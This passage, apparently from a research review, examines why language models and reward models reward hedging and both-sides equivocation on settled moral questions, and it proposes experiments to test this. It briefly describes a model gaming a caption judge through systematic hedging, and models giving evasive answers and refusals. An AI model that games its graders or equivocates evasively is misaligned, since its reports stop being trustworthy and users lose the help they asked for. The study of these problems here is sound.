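Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions caused some of InstructGPT's hedging. They had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and wrote that this "may tend to reward outputs that hedge". They didn't test this by collecting labelers' choices without the instruction or by counting how often the model hedged.

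They noticed that the model sometimes claimed a simple question had no single answer and then listed several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. This fault goes beyond adding an extra "perhaps". It resembles a both-sides answer, although their published example, the cannonball and the pumpkin, is a factual question.

The paper reprints part of the instructions for the models' final evaluation, and that excerpt doesn't include the humility instruction. Contractors were to favor clear language, answers to the question the user meant to ask, and replies that didn't ramble. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the model should point out that the premise is false rather than reply "It's not totally clear". A contractor who followed that example would probably mark down "There are two sides to this" as a reply about the foreman.

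However, those instructions applied to the final evaluation, when contractors usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project, and contractors had put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. The excerpt is therefore an imperfect guide to what contractors had read when they made the choices that trained the reward model.

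Evasive answers can also have causes other than raters' preferences. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was "no clear answer", described several theories and left the matter to each individual. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. OpenAI was still working on the problem four years later. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to its published guidelines clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

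### Other influences on the raters

The InstructGPT rating form could have made contractors wary of moral verdicts, even without an instruction to prefer hedging. It asked them to score each answer from 1 to 7 and then tick yes or no for a list of properties, including sexual content, violent content, harmful advice and "Expresses moral judgment". Most of the other items were faults, so a contractor could reasonably have concluded that moral judgment was one too. The reward model learned from the contractors' rankings, not from these boxes, so any influence would have been indirect.

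The hiring process may have had a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Sensitive text meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political or "judgemental" text. People who are good at spotting judgmental language may be more cautious than most users about an answer that bluntly calls someone wrong, though they don't necessarily dislike such language.

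For borderline cases in the final evaluation, contractors were told to ask which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant" trying to help them. Someone who would want a friend to say "The foreman was wrong" might find it out of place from a customer service agent.

The treatment of ties can also make a weak preference look stronger. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged contractors to declare ties between answers of similar quality, and then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Suppose contractors see 100 pairs that differ only in a hedge. They declare 82 ties, choose the hedged answer 10 times and choose the direct answer 8 times (the numbers are invented). If each tie counted as half a choice for each side, the hedged answer would win 51% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04. Without the ties, it wins 10 times out of 18, and the gap is

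$$\ln(10/8) \approx 0.22$$

Almost none of the raters in this example care about the hedge, but the reward model would learn roughly the same gap as it would from raters who split 55 to 45 with no ties.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It is a better source on the company's intentions than on the raters', because it isn't a set of rating instructions. It also can't explain the choices of the InstructGPT contractors, who finished their work before the first version appeared.

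The default behaviors in the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec already included "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty", as Mowshowitz reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A later version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, explained objectivity as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* reported that this neutrality could extend to subjects that some people find "morally wrong or offensive". OpenAI said it aimed to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

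A both-sides answer about assisted dying would therefore be more or less what OpenAI asked for. The foreman's case is less clear. The passage is about representing significant viewpoints, and no significant viewpoint favors locking fire exits to prevent breaks, so it seems to allow the answer "The foreman was wrong". However, "without imposing an editorial stance" could rule that answer out if any moral verdict counts as a stance.

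OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced an October 2026 reorganization of the Model Spec, which now rests on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency and show care. Objectivity remains the default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it has guessed what the user prefers, as 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar".

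Two of the five values are directly relevant to hedging. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty justifies a hedge when there is real doubt, but there is none in the foreman's case. Answering "yes", with reasons, when a user asks whether the foreman was wrong is also compatible with supporting agency, because the user can still disagree and may find it easier to think the question through with an argument to respond to.

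In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the revised text also warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" by privately deciding what a person really wants or what society should choose. Giving a moral opinion on request is different, so the warning is weak support for equivocation.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. For hedging, the difficult cases fall between the foreman case and the assisted dying case, where it isn't clear whether a question is settled. If raters received only obvious examples, they would have to decide for themselves which of these questions are settled.

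### The case for deliberate balance

Some writers defend balance on controversial topics as a goal in itself. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of a debate should approve of an answer and feel that it fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on each side. An answer with 60% approval on both sides would therefore be more neutral than one with 80% on one side and 40% on the other.

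Ordinary ratings could easily favor the less neutral answer. If 70% of the raters are on the side that prefers the second answer, its overall approval is 68%, against 60% for the first. To apply Stray's standard, developers need to know which side each rater is on. They can then check whether both sides find a balanced-sounding answer fair. The standard applies only to controversial topics, so it doesn't cover the foreman's case, where there aren't two sides whose approval needs to be equal.

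A less sympathetic critique on the LessWrong page for *On OpenAI's Model Spec* calls a vague both-sides approach a common choice for institutions that don't want to look biased, but "not good enough for high stakes situations". It recommends explicitly separating factual claims from value judgments. An answer about assisted dying could then state the evidence on safeguards plainly and present both sides only on the disputed values. In the foreman example, there would be little left to dispute, since almost everyone accepts both the facts and the value of the workers' lives.

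None of these documents shows that the models behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". If a current model equivocates about the foreman, it could be applying the objectivity default too broadly or failing to follow the guidelines.

### What people say they value and what they rate highly

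Asking people whether they want balanced answers might not predict their ratings very well, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analyzed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Each participant then held several conversations. In the first turn of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

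PRISM is more relevant to moral questions than most rating datasets, because about 61% of its conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality mattered when they chose their favorite first answer. The table shows the average ratings, on scales that run to 100.

| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Importance in choosing the answer |
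|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Diversity | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Diversity, presumably of viewpoints, is the closest of these to balance. People rated it moderately important beforehand and less important when they explained their choices. The average rating for values rose by almost 13 points. This increase is hard to interpret because participants could mark a quality as not applicable, and the average excludes those answers. But it could mean that people prefer answers that match their own moral views. If so, they might like a direct verdict when they agree with it and a both-sides answer when they don't.

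Chen and colleagues then compared the stated priorities with the scores. They measured 12 features of the text, seven designed to match the qualities in the survey and five that the survey hadn't asked about. The extra features, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as the other seven. People who said a quality mattered to them favored models that other participants considered strong in that quality, but they didn't favor answers that scored higher on the text feature designed to match it.

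Asking raters about principles is a poor way to find out whether they want hedges, because a rater who says "I value honesty about uncertainty" may reward answers that seem honest without rewarding the word "perhaps". Specific comments were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. If the same holds for hedging, which it may not, a comment such as "It should have told me whether the foreman was wrong" would be a better clue than a score for the importance of balance.

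People also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. But Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate these differences well. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's choices combined.

If tastes in hedging vary in the same way, an average could hide the variation. Raters might choose hedged answers 55% of the time because every rater slightly prefers them, or because 10% of raters always choose them and the rest choose at random. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn the same reward gap of 0.20 in both cases. In the second case, most users would get hedges that only a minority of raters wanted.

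Some evidence suggests that raters prefer confident answers over hedged ones. Earlier research reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and the counts in Zhou and colleagues' dataset show a slight preference for confident answers. The evidence is clearer for refusals, with Chatbot Arena users voting heavily against those made on ethical grounds.

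### A preference for politeness that brings hedges with it

In some sets of preference pairs, the chosen answers are strongly associated with hedging even though no human rater picked them. For the politeness pairs in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 medical questions, and the politer one was labeled as chosen. The chosen answers average 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43, but this difference isn't evidence of what human raters prefer.

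The chosen answers contain more hedges mostly because they are longer. The rates are similar, at 4.4 hedges per 100 tokens in the chosen answers and 4.1 in the rejected ones. In the published example, the rejected answer is more hedged. It begins "It might be useful to consider" and uses "generally", "usually" and "often", while the chosen answer thanks the user for reaching out and sympathizes.

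Even so, training a leading reward model on these pairs strengthened the link between its scores and hedging. On a separate set of 799 pairs, each with one harmful and one sound answer, the rank correlation between the score gap and the difference in hedge words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Training the model to favor polite answers apparently also made it favor hedged ones.

The correlation could have changed without hedges earning more points. Before the extra training, the reward model separated harmful from sound advice by an average of 37 points, with a standard deviation of about 13. Afterward, it separated them by an average of only 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2. When the gaps are this small, minor features of the wording can account for more of the variation even if their effect in points hasn't grown. Scoring matched answers with and without hedges, before and after training,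 would give a clearer result.

The original reward model never preferred the harmful answer, but after training on politeness it preferred that answer in 9.5% of pairs. The paper suggests this may be because the harmful answers contained more hedges on average. They were also more reassuring, and the politeness training may have rewarded that instead.

### Hedges that make criticism easier to hear

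Raters who choose a hedged answer may also have good reasons. Hedging is one feature of what psychologists call "conversational receptiveness", which is language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Other features include emphasizing agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective and phrasing things positively. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that link such language to greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict.

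A receptive speaker can still disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a user likes a poem that the model considers bad. A receptive reply acknowledges the poem's appeal but expresses the view that it has important flaws. A similar reply to the foreman himself might include a hedge and an acknowledgment and still give a verdict: "I can see you were under pressure to keep the line running, but I think it was wrong to lock the exits."

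Isley and colleagues tested such language on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, half written by people and half by chatbots. Language models rewrote each reply to be more receptive while keeping its conclusion. Then 200 participants each read five posts and compared the original reply to each with its rewrite.

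People rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.67), but rated the rewrites of chatbot replies only 0.13 points higher (0.02 to 0.24). Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, and they were more willing to seek advice from its author. The overall pattern held among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster's position doesn't explain it.

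The small result for chatbot replies is more relevant to reward models. The rewriting had made both kinds of reply much more receptive, by 2.70 standard deviations for the human comments and 2.20 for the chatbot replies, so the gap between 1.50 for human comments and 0.13 for chatbot replies isn't simply due to a weaker edit. The chatbot replies left less to improve than the human comments, which were often harsh or contained little beyond a verdict. Participants may mainly have welcomed the removal of that harshness.

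Length doesn't explain the preference, since on average the rewrites added 6.5 words to human comments and removed 0.6 from chatbot replies. But the rewrites changed several features at once, and the hedges may have contributed little. Testing one version that added only "I think" to the verdict and another that added only the acknowledgment would show which change people liked.

Both versions told the poster they were in the wrong, so the experiment supports hedges as part of a tactful verdict, but not moral equivocation. It also suggests some caution about measures of indirectness, such as the one Cheng and colleagues used to study personal advice. When Isley and colleagues made human comments more receptive, the comments scored higher on a combined measure of social sycophancy that includes indirectness, even though 97.9% of them kept their verdict.

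Tact can still turn into equivocation. Isley and colleagues found that simply prompting models to be more receptive can also make them defer more to the user. Anchoring the model first to its own independent judgment made its replies much more receptive without this extra deference. Instructions could likewise have raters check whether an answer reaches the right verdict before they judge how considerately it is delivered.

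### Whether anyone intended the hedging

Whether developers and raters wanted hedged answers seems to depend on the kind of question. On contested political topics, OpenAI clearly wants neutral answers by default. In the InstructGPT project, it wanted humility but not evasive replies to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues listed such replies among the model's mistakes. If their suspicion is right, raters applied a sensible instruction too widely. For settled moral questions, there is no good evidence that developers or raters wanted equivocation.

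An annotation study could distinguish the possible explanations. Researchers would write matched pairs about settled questions, with the hedge as the only difference, and ask the developer's own staff to choose the answers they want the model to give. They would then randomly assign raters to instructions that either ask for humility or don't mention it. The explanations predict different choices:

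| Explanation for the hedging | Developer's staff | Raters without the humility instruction | Raters with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Hedged | Any result | Hedged |
| Tolerated | Direct | Hedged | Hedged |
| Instruction applied too widely | Direct | No preference | Hedged |
| Side effect of length or politeness | Direct | No preference | No preference |

To confirm a side effect, the researchers would also need to train a reward model on ordinary, unmatched pairs and show that it still scores hedged answers higher. "Tolerated" covers cases where raters like hedges on their own and the developer hasn't told them not to reward hedging.

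The study should include contested questions, where staff may well want hedges. It should also include a second set of pairs that compare both-sides answers with direct verdicts of equal length, because raters who accept "I think the foreman was wrong" might still reject an answer that gives no verdict. It would also help to ask raters what they would change about the losing answer, because Chen and colleagues learned much more from specific requests than from general priorities.

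Detecting a small preference takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split, researchers need about 780 independent choices. To show that an instruction raises the rate from 50% to 55%, they need about 1,560 choices with the instruction and 1,560 without it. If they want to test several kinds of question separately, they need that many for each kind.

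## Why the preference might change with the kind of question

On factual questions, reward models identified the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often when it began with an expression of doubt, yet LLM judges gave image descriptions slightly higher scores after Liang and colleagues softened them. Skywork's leading 8B reward model shows both tendencies, so different scorers may not fully explain the contrast. It penalized doubt in Fein and colleagues' factual answers and rewarded a declaration of objectivity in Wang and colleagues' political ones.

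The model could have one preference that changes with the topic, so that the same phrase lowers the score of an answer about chemistry and raises the score of an answer about politics. Or it could have two unrelated preferences that apply to every topic, one against admitting ignorance and one for sounding fair. These explanations predict different scores in the foreman example. If the preference changes with the topic, a reward model might favor any sort of hedge in an answer about locked fire exits, because the question is a moral one. If the same two preferences apply to every topic, "I'm not sure" would still lower the score, and only some kinds of caution would raise it.

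At least four explanations are possible. The evidence for them comes from factual questions, political prompts, general preference data and one-word answers about values, and none of it involves hedged answers to settled moral questions.

### Training data that teaches different lessons

Developers often combine two kinds of preference pairs. For helpfulness data, raters pick the more useful answer to an ordinary request. For harmlessness data, they pick the less harmful answer to a prompt that invites a dangerous or offensive reply. A hedged answer about the boiling point of ethanol would probably lose in the helpfulness data, while a cautious answer to a provocative question about religion could easily win in the harmlessness data. Because a reward model reads the prompt along with the answer, it can learn to penalize hedging on some topics and favor caution on others. The foreman's question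 mentions danger and wrongdoing, so a reward model might score answers to it as if it were a harmlessness prompt.

Reward models can have preferences that are limited to one topic. When Wang and colleagues added lists to answers, the Skywork model's score rose by 2.30 on how-to questions but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. Bold text raised the score by 1.04 on the how-to questions and by 0.39 on the mixture.

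The penalty for hedging also varies among factual questions. Fein and colleagues measured how often a hedged right answer outscored a direct wrong one. For the three 8B reward models they tested, the rates were 26.5%, 35.1% and 47.1% on school mathematics but 66.8%, 77.7% and 62.8% on the trivia questions in PlausibleQA. Some of the difference may arise because the models recognize right answers more easily on one benchmark than on the other. The hedging phrase was the same on both, so its wording alone can't explain the difference. Neither benchmark has much to do with harm, which suggests that topics can matter for reasons unrelated to harmlessness data.

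*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers less direct evidence. The method corrects reward models for biases such as length and confidence. For each new dataset, it measures how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and corrects for the most influential ones. Choosing the corrections separately for each dataset improved accuracy, so the biases that matter most probably differ between datasets. But the measure doesn't capture the direction of the effect, so it can't show that a preference reverses.

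Other evidence counts against the idea that reward models learn a general preference for caution. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair of answers was left out of five subsets, so they could compare how well the models ranked it with and without having trained on it. On new pairs, the models tended to favor answers that complied with the request. They did much worse when raters had chosen a refusal, and had to memorize those cases. In PRISM, the dataset with many conversations about values, they also had to memorize cases where raters chose answers with disclaimers. A model that had learned when raters want caution should have been able to predict these choices in new pairs.

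What a reward model learns also depends on who rated the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for describing the preferences in feedback data and applied it to seven datasets. They found that when users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, voted against refusals, they often favored toxic content. A reward model trained mainly on those votes would be unlikely to learn caution on sensitive topics.

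To test this explanation, researchers could train two reward models from the same base model, one on helpfulness pairs and one on harmlessness pairs. If it is right, adding a hedge should lower the helpfulness model's score on every topic. On moral questions, the same hedge should lower the harmlessness model's score less, or raise it. In a third model trained on both kinds of pairs, the hedge should lower the score only on factual questions.

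### Phrases that mean different things

Readers can take "I'm not entirely sure" as a sign that the speaker may not know the answer. A caveat can add information about the subject, such as that the factory's owner shares the blame. A reward model could penalize apparent incompetence and reward extra information on every topic, without any general preference about hedging. Telling raters to reward humility, as InstructGPT's instructions did, wouldn't prevent this if they saw humility in a careful qualification but not in an admission of ignorance.

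Hedges may also help against a judge that looks for false claims, because a softened claim is less likely to be judged false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions, using a judge that compares the claims in them. It penalizes captions that use words like "possibly" and "appears" too often, to stop the model from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. Hedging would be less useful in an answer about the foreman, where the judge has no picture to check.

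But scorers penalize more than admissions of ignorance. In a follow-up to their study of AI reviewers, Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions of the research papers and kept the boosters. All three models in this test gave lower scores. Scores also fell when the researchers added boosters to the cautious versions and left most of the hedges in place. Hedges in a research paper usually limit a claim rather than admit that the author doesn't know the subject, so this is some evidence against a simple division between doubt, which scorers penalize, and careful qualification, which they don't. However, reviewers may have particular reasons to want firm claims from a paper.

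If the score depends on the phrase used rather than the kind of question, "I'm not entirely sure" should lower it about equally on factual, settled moral and contested moral questions. An informative caveat should raise it on all three.

### Longer or more polished answers

Caveats make answers longer, so a scorer that favors long answers would favor caveated ones even if it ignored their content. Conversely, longer captions naturally contain more hedges, so *ClaimDiff-RL* allows them more hedges before the penalty starts. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.905.

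Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied on length when ranking new pairs. The pairs the models got right with or without training on them tended to involve long, neutral answers that fully complied with the request. Many both-sides answers fit this description. The pairs the models had to memorize often had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word.

A preference for length doesn't by itself explain the penalty for doubt, because "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also makes an answer longer. Length could explain the penalty only if the preference for it changes with the topic, and there are some signs that it does. When Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct solutions to mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 67.7% for the leading Skywork model and from 81.2% to 56.2% for the Allen Institute's model. Yet on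 RewardBench 2, a broader test set, the same Skywork model's scores correlated positively with length (0.27), though the longer answers there may simply have been better. If the model does penalize padding in mathematics and reward length elsewhere, then length alone could explain why a preface loses points on one kind of question and a caveat gains them on another.

Polish is a less convincing explanation for the Skywork model's political scores, since putting three spaces between words raised them too.

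A researcher can test the effect of length by adding filler that has as many words as the hedge or caveat but expresses no doubt and qualifies nothing. If length is the whole explanation, the filler should change the score by the same amount.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's leanings may survive the training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

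The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score many one-word answers. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then ranked the words by score and looked up their categories in dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary covers "agency", or individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and "communion", or relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

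When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they leaned toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

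Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves, both before and after those models had learned to follow instructions. To compare two language models, they gave each word the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the Gemma model gives to the word and $q$ the probability under the Llama model. The difference of logarithms works like the reward in DPO, and the first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

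The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and, with about 77,000 preference pairs, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. After training on different amounts of data from another source, they concluded that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

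A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned more strongly toward communion than Gemma did, and its difference from the Llama-based model remained even after training on 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from other developers still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

This research concerns values expressed in single words, not hedging. A reward model's ranking of "freedom" above "love" doesn't show how it scores "I think". The study does make it plausible that a reward model could also inherit its base model's hedging habits. If people write "I think" more often before moral opinions than before facts, a language model trained on their writing may assign the phrase a higher probability before moral opinions.

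Fein and colleagues' results give only limited support to this explanation. Their two 8B Skywork models had the same training process but different base models, and hedging reduced the Llama-based model's accuracy by 4.0 points more than the Qwen-based model's. The Allen Institute's model, which had the same Llama base but different training, lost 4.5 points less than Skywork's Llama-based model. Changing the training therefore made about as much difference as changing the base. On PlausibleQA, the two Llama-based models had opposite preferences between hedged and direct wrong answers.

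If the base model is the cause, reward models trained on the same pairs from different base models should score hedges differently. Each reward model's preferences should match the probabilities its base model gave to hedged and direct answers before that training, and the differences between reward models should shrink as preference data grows.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate the four explanations, researchers could add the same endings to answers on factual, settled moral and contested moral questions. Each of these endings adds seven words to the direct verdict:

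| Ending | Answer about the foreman |
|---|---|
| Hedge | "The foreman was wrong to lock the exits, but I'm not entirely sure about this." |
| Caveat | "The foreman was wrong to lock the exits, though there is more to the story." |
| Filler | "The foreman was wrong to lock the exits, which answers the question that you asked." |

The endings would also fit "Sound travels faster in water than in air" and "A doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die". The factual questions should be as settled as the foreman's case. For the contested questions, half the answers should take each side, so that a reward model's preference for one side doesn't affect the average. Subtracting the filler version's score from the other two scores removes the effect of length.

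| Explanation | Hedge compared with filler | Caveat compared with filler | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different lessons by topic | Lower on factual questions, but less so or even higher on contested moral ones | Also does better on contested moral questions than on factual ones | The change depends on harmlessness pairs in the training data |
| Different phrases | Lower on all three kinds | Higher on all three kinds | Other expressions of self-doubt also lose points |
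| Length | No difference | No difference | Filler alone changes the score |
| Base model | Depends on the base | Depends on the base | The pattern matches the base model's own probabilities |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, the hedge might lower scores on all questions, but by less on contested ones, which would suggest that both the phrase and the topic matter.

Settled moral questions, such as the one about the foreman, matter most for studying moral equivocation. If a reward model scores hedges on them the way it scores hedges on contested moral questions like assisted dying, it is probably responding to the moral subject, and training could teach a policy to hedge where it shouldn't. It would be much less worrying if the model scored them like hedges about the speed of sound, because it would then probably be responding to how much people disagree.

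Testing the first and last explanations also requires training new reward models. These would cover the four combinations of two base models and two kinds of preference data, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training each combination on about 13,000 pairs and again on about 106,000, the smallest and largest amounts that Christian and colleagues took from their second source, would show whether more data weakens any influence of the base model.

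The experiment needs many questions because the differences between kinds of question may be small. If the score gap between the hedge and the filler varied across questions with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), researchers would need about 770 questions of each kind to estimate the difference between two kinds to within 0.2 points.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* sorts its list of hedges into verbs, modals, adverbs and explicit statements of uncertainty. Repeating the test with one hedge from each group would also help.

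Both-sides answers need a separate comparison, because adding a seven-word ending to a verdict can't turn it into a survey of opposing views. To match the lengths without filler, researchers could borrow the approach Bharadwaj and colleagues used for vague answers, and explain more fully in the direct verdict why locking the exits was wrong.

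## Whether direct verdicts are scored equally across political directions

A reward model could penalize direct answers on one side of a political question but not the other. For example, it could give a lower score to "The government should admit fewer immigrants" for its bluntness, but not to "The government should admit more immigrants." A policy trained on those scores would learn to state one side's views plainly and qualify the other's.

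Nearly all the evidence on this comes from contested political questions, and much of it measures what chatbots write rather than how scorers rate it. One study, on human rights, uses questions that are closer to settled moral ones.

### Political lean and the cost of directness

Tests for political bias in a scorer usually check whether it prefers left-leaning or right-leaning content. A scorer that passes can still penalize directness more on one side, and a scorer that fails can penalize it equally on both. These invented scores show one scorer of each kind:

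| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| "The government should admit more immigrants." | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "I think the government should admit more immigrants." | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| "The government should admit fewer immigrants." | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| "I think the government should admit fewer immigrants." | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Scorer A rates the left-leaning answer 0.5 points higher than the right-leaning one, and adding "I think" lowers both scores by 0.2. Scorer B gives the two direct answers the same score, so a test that used only direct answers would show no political lean. But adding "I think" lowers B's score for the left-leaning answer by 0.2 and raises its score for the right-leaning one by 0.3. A policy trained on B's scores would learn to hedge only when it argues for less immigration.

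To isolate this, one calculates the hedging effect on each side and subtracts:

$$D_{\text{pol}} = H_{\text{right}} - H_{\text{left}} = \left[r(\text{right, hedged}) - r(\text{right, direct})\right] - \left[r(\text{left, hedged}) - r(\text{left, direct})\right]$$

The result is 0 for scorer A and +0.5 for scorer B. A positive value means being direct instead of hedging lowers the score of right-leaning answers more than that of left-leaning ones. Any effect of the answer's position on immigration cancels out, because each bracket compares two answers that take the same position.

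That only works if the hedge leaves the position intact. Suppose researchers replaced both direct answers with the same both-sides answer, which scores $b$. Then $H_{\text{right}}$ is $b - r(\text{right, direct})$, $H_{\text{left}}$ is $b - r(\text{left, direct})$, and the difference is

$$D_{\text{pol}} = r(\text{left, direct}) - r(\text{right, direct})$$

This reflects only the scorer's political lean. Scorer A would get +0.5 and would seem to penalize directness on the right, even though adding "I think" affects its scores equally on both sides. A hedge strong enough to weaken the position would cause a smaller version of the same problem.

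### Reward models that score left-leaning statements higher

The main evidence on political lean comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was stronger in larger models, but the three also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the cause.

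Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering facts about people and places, school science, common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by chatbots. On each dataset they trained Pythia models of three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the larger models usually leaned further left. Because the three sizes shared training data and a base model family, this is better evidence that size affects the lean, although the researchers trained the smallest model with a different method.

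The size of the lean depended heavily on the topic. The table shows how many points higher left-leaning statements scored in the researchers' regression, calculated by adding each topic's coefficient to the main effect. Negative numbers mean that right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
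| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Infrastructure | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labor unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.37 corresponds to a rater choosing the left-leaning statement about 80% of the time. This figure is rough because the regression pools three reward models whose scores may have different ranges. For the same reason, the smaller numbers in the last column don't show that training on facts produces a weaker lean.

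Surprisingly, training on facts produced a political lean. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of the examples in one dataset and under 1% in the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning statements share a style. Style could explain the lean for the facts that chatbots had written, but not for the other three datasets. All 12 reward models started from Pythia, so they may have inherited the lean from their base models, as Christian and colleagues found for other values.

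Some of the measured lean could also come from the statements themselves. A small language model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements may be less typical of their side. The statements can also differ in tone. One published pair contrasts a left-leaning statement that investing in clean energy will create jobs with a right-leaning statement that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that scored optimistic sentences higher would appear to lean left on that pair. On climate change, the two sides sometimes disagree about facts, so a preference for accurate statements could look like a political one.

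The three reward models trained on human preferences date from around 2023, and a clear replication on the leading reward models of 2025 and 2026 is hard to find. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) covers the broader question of whose opinions reward models favor. Wang and colleagues tested a newer Skywork model on political questions, but their tests used a declaration of objectivity, which doesn't favor either side.

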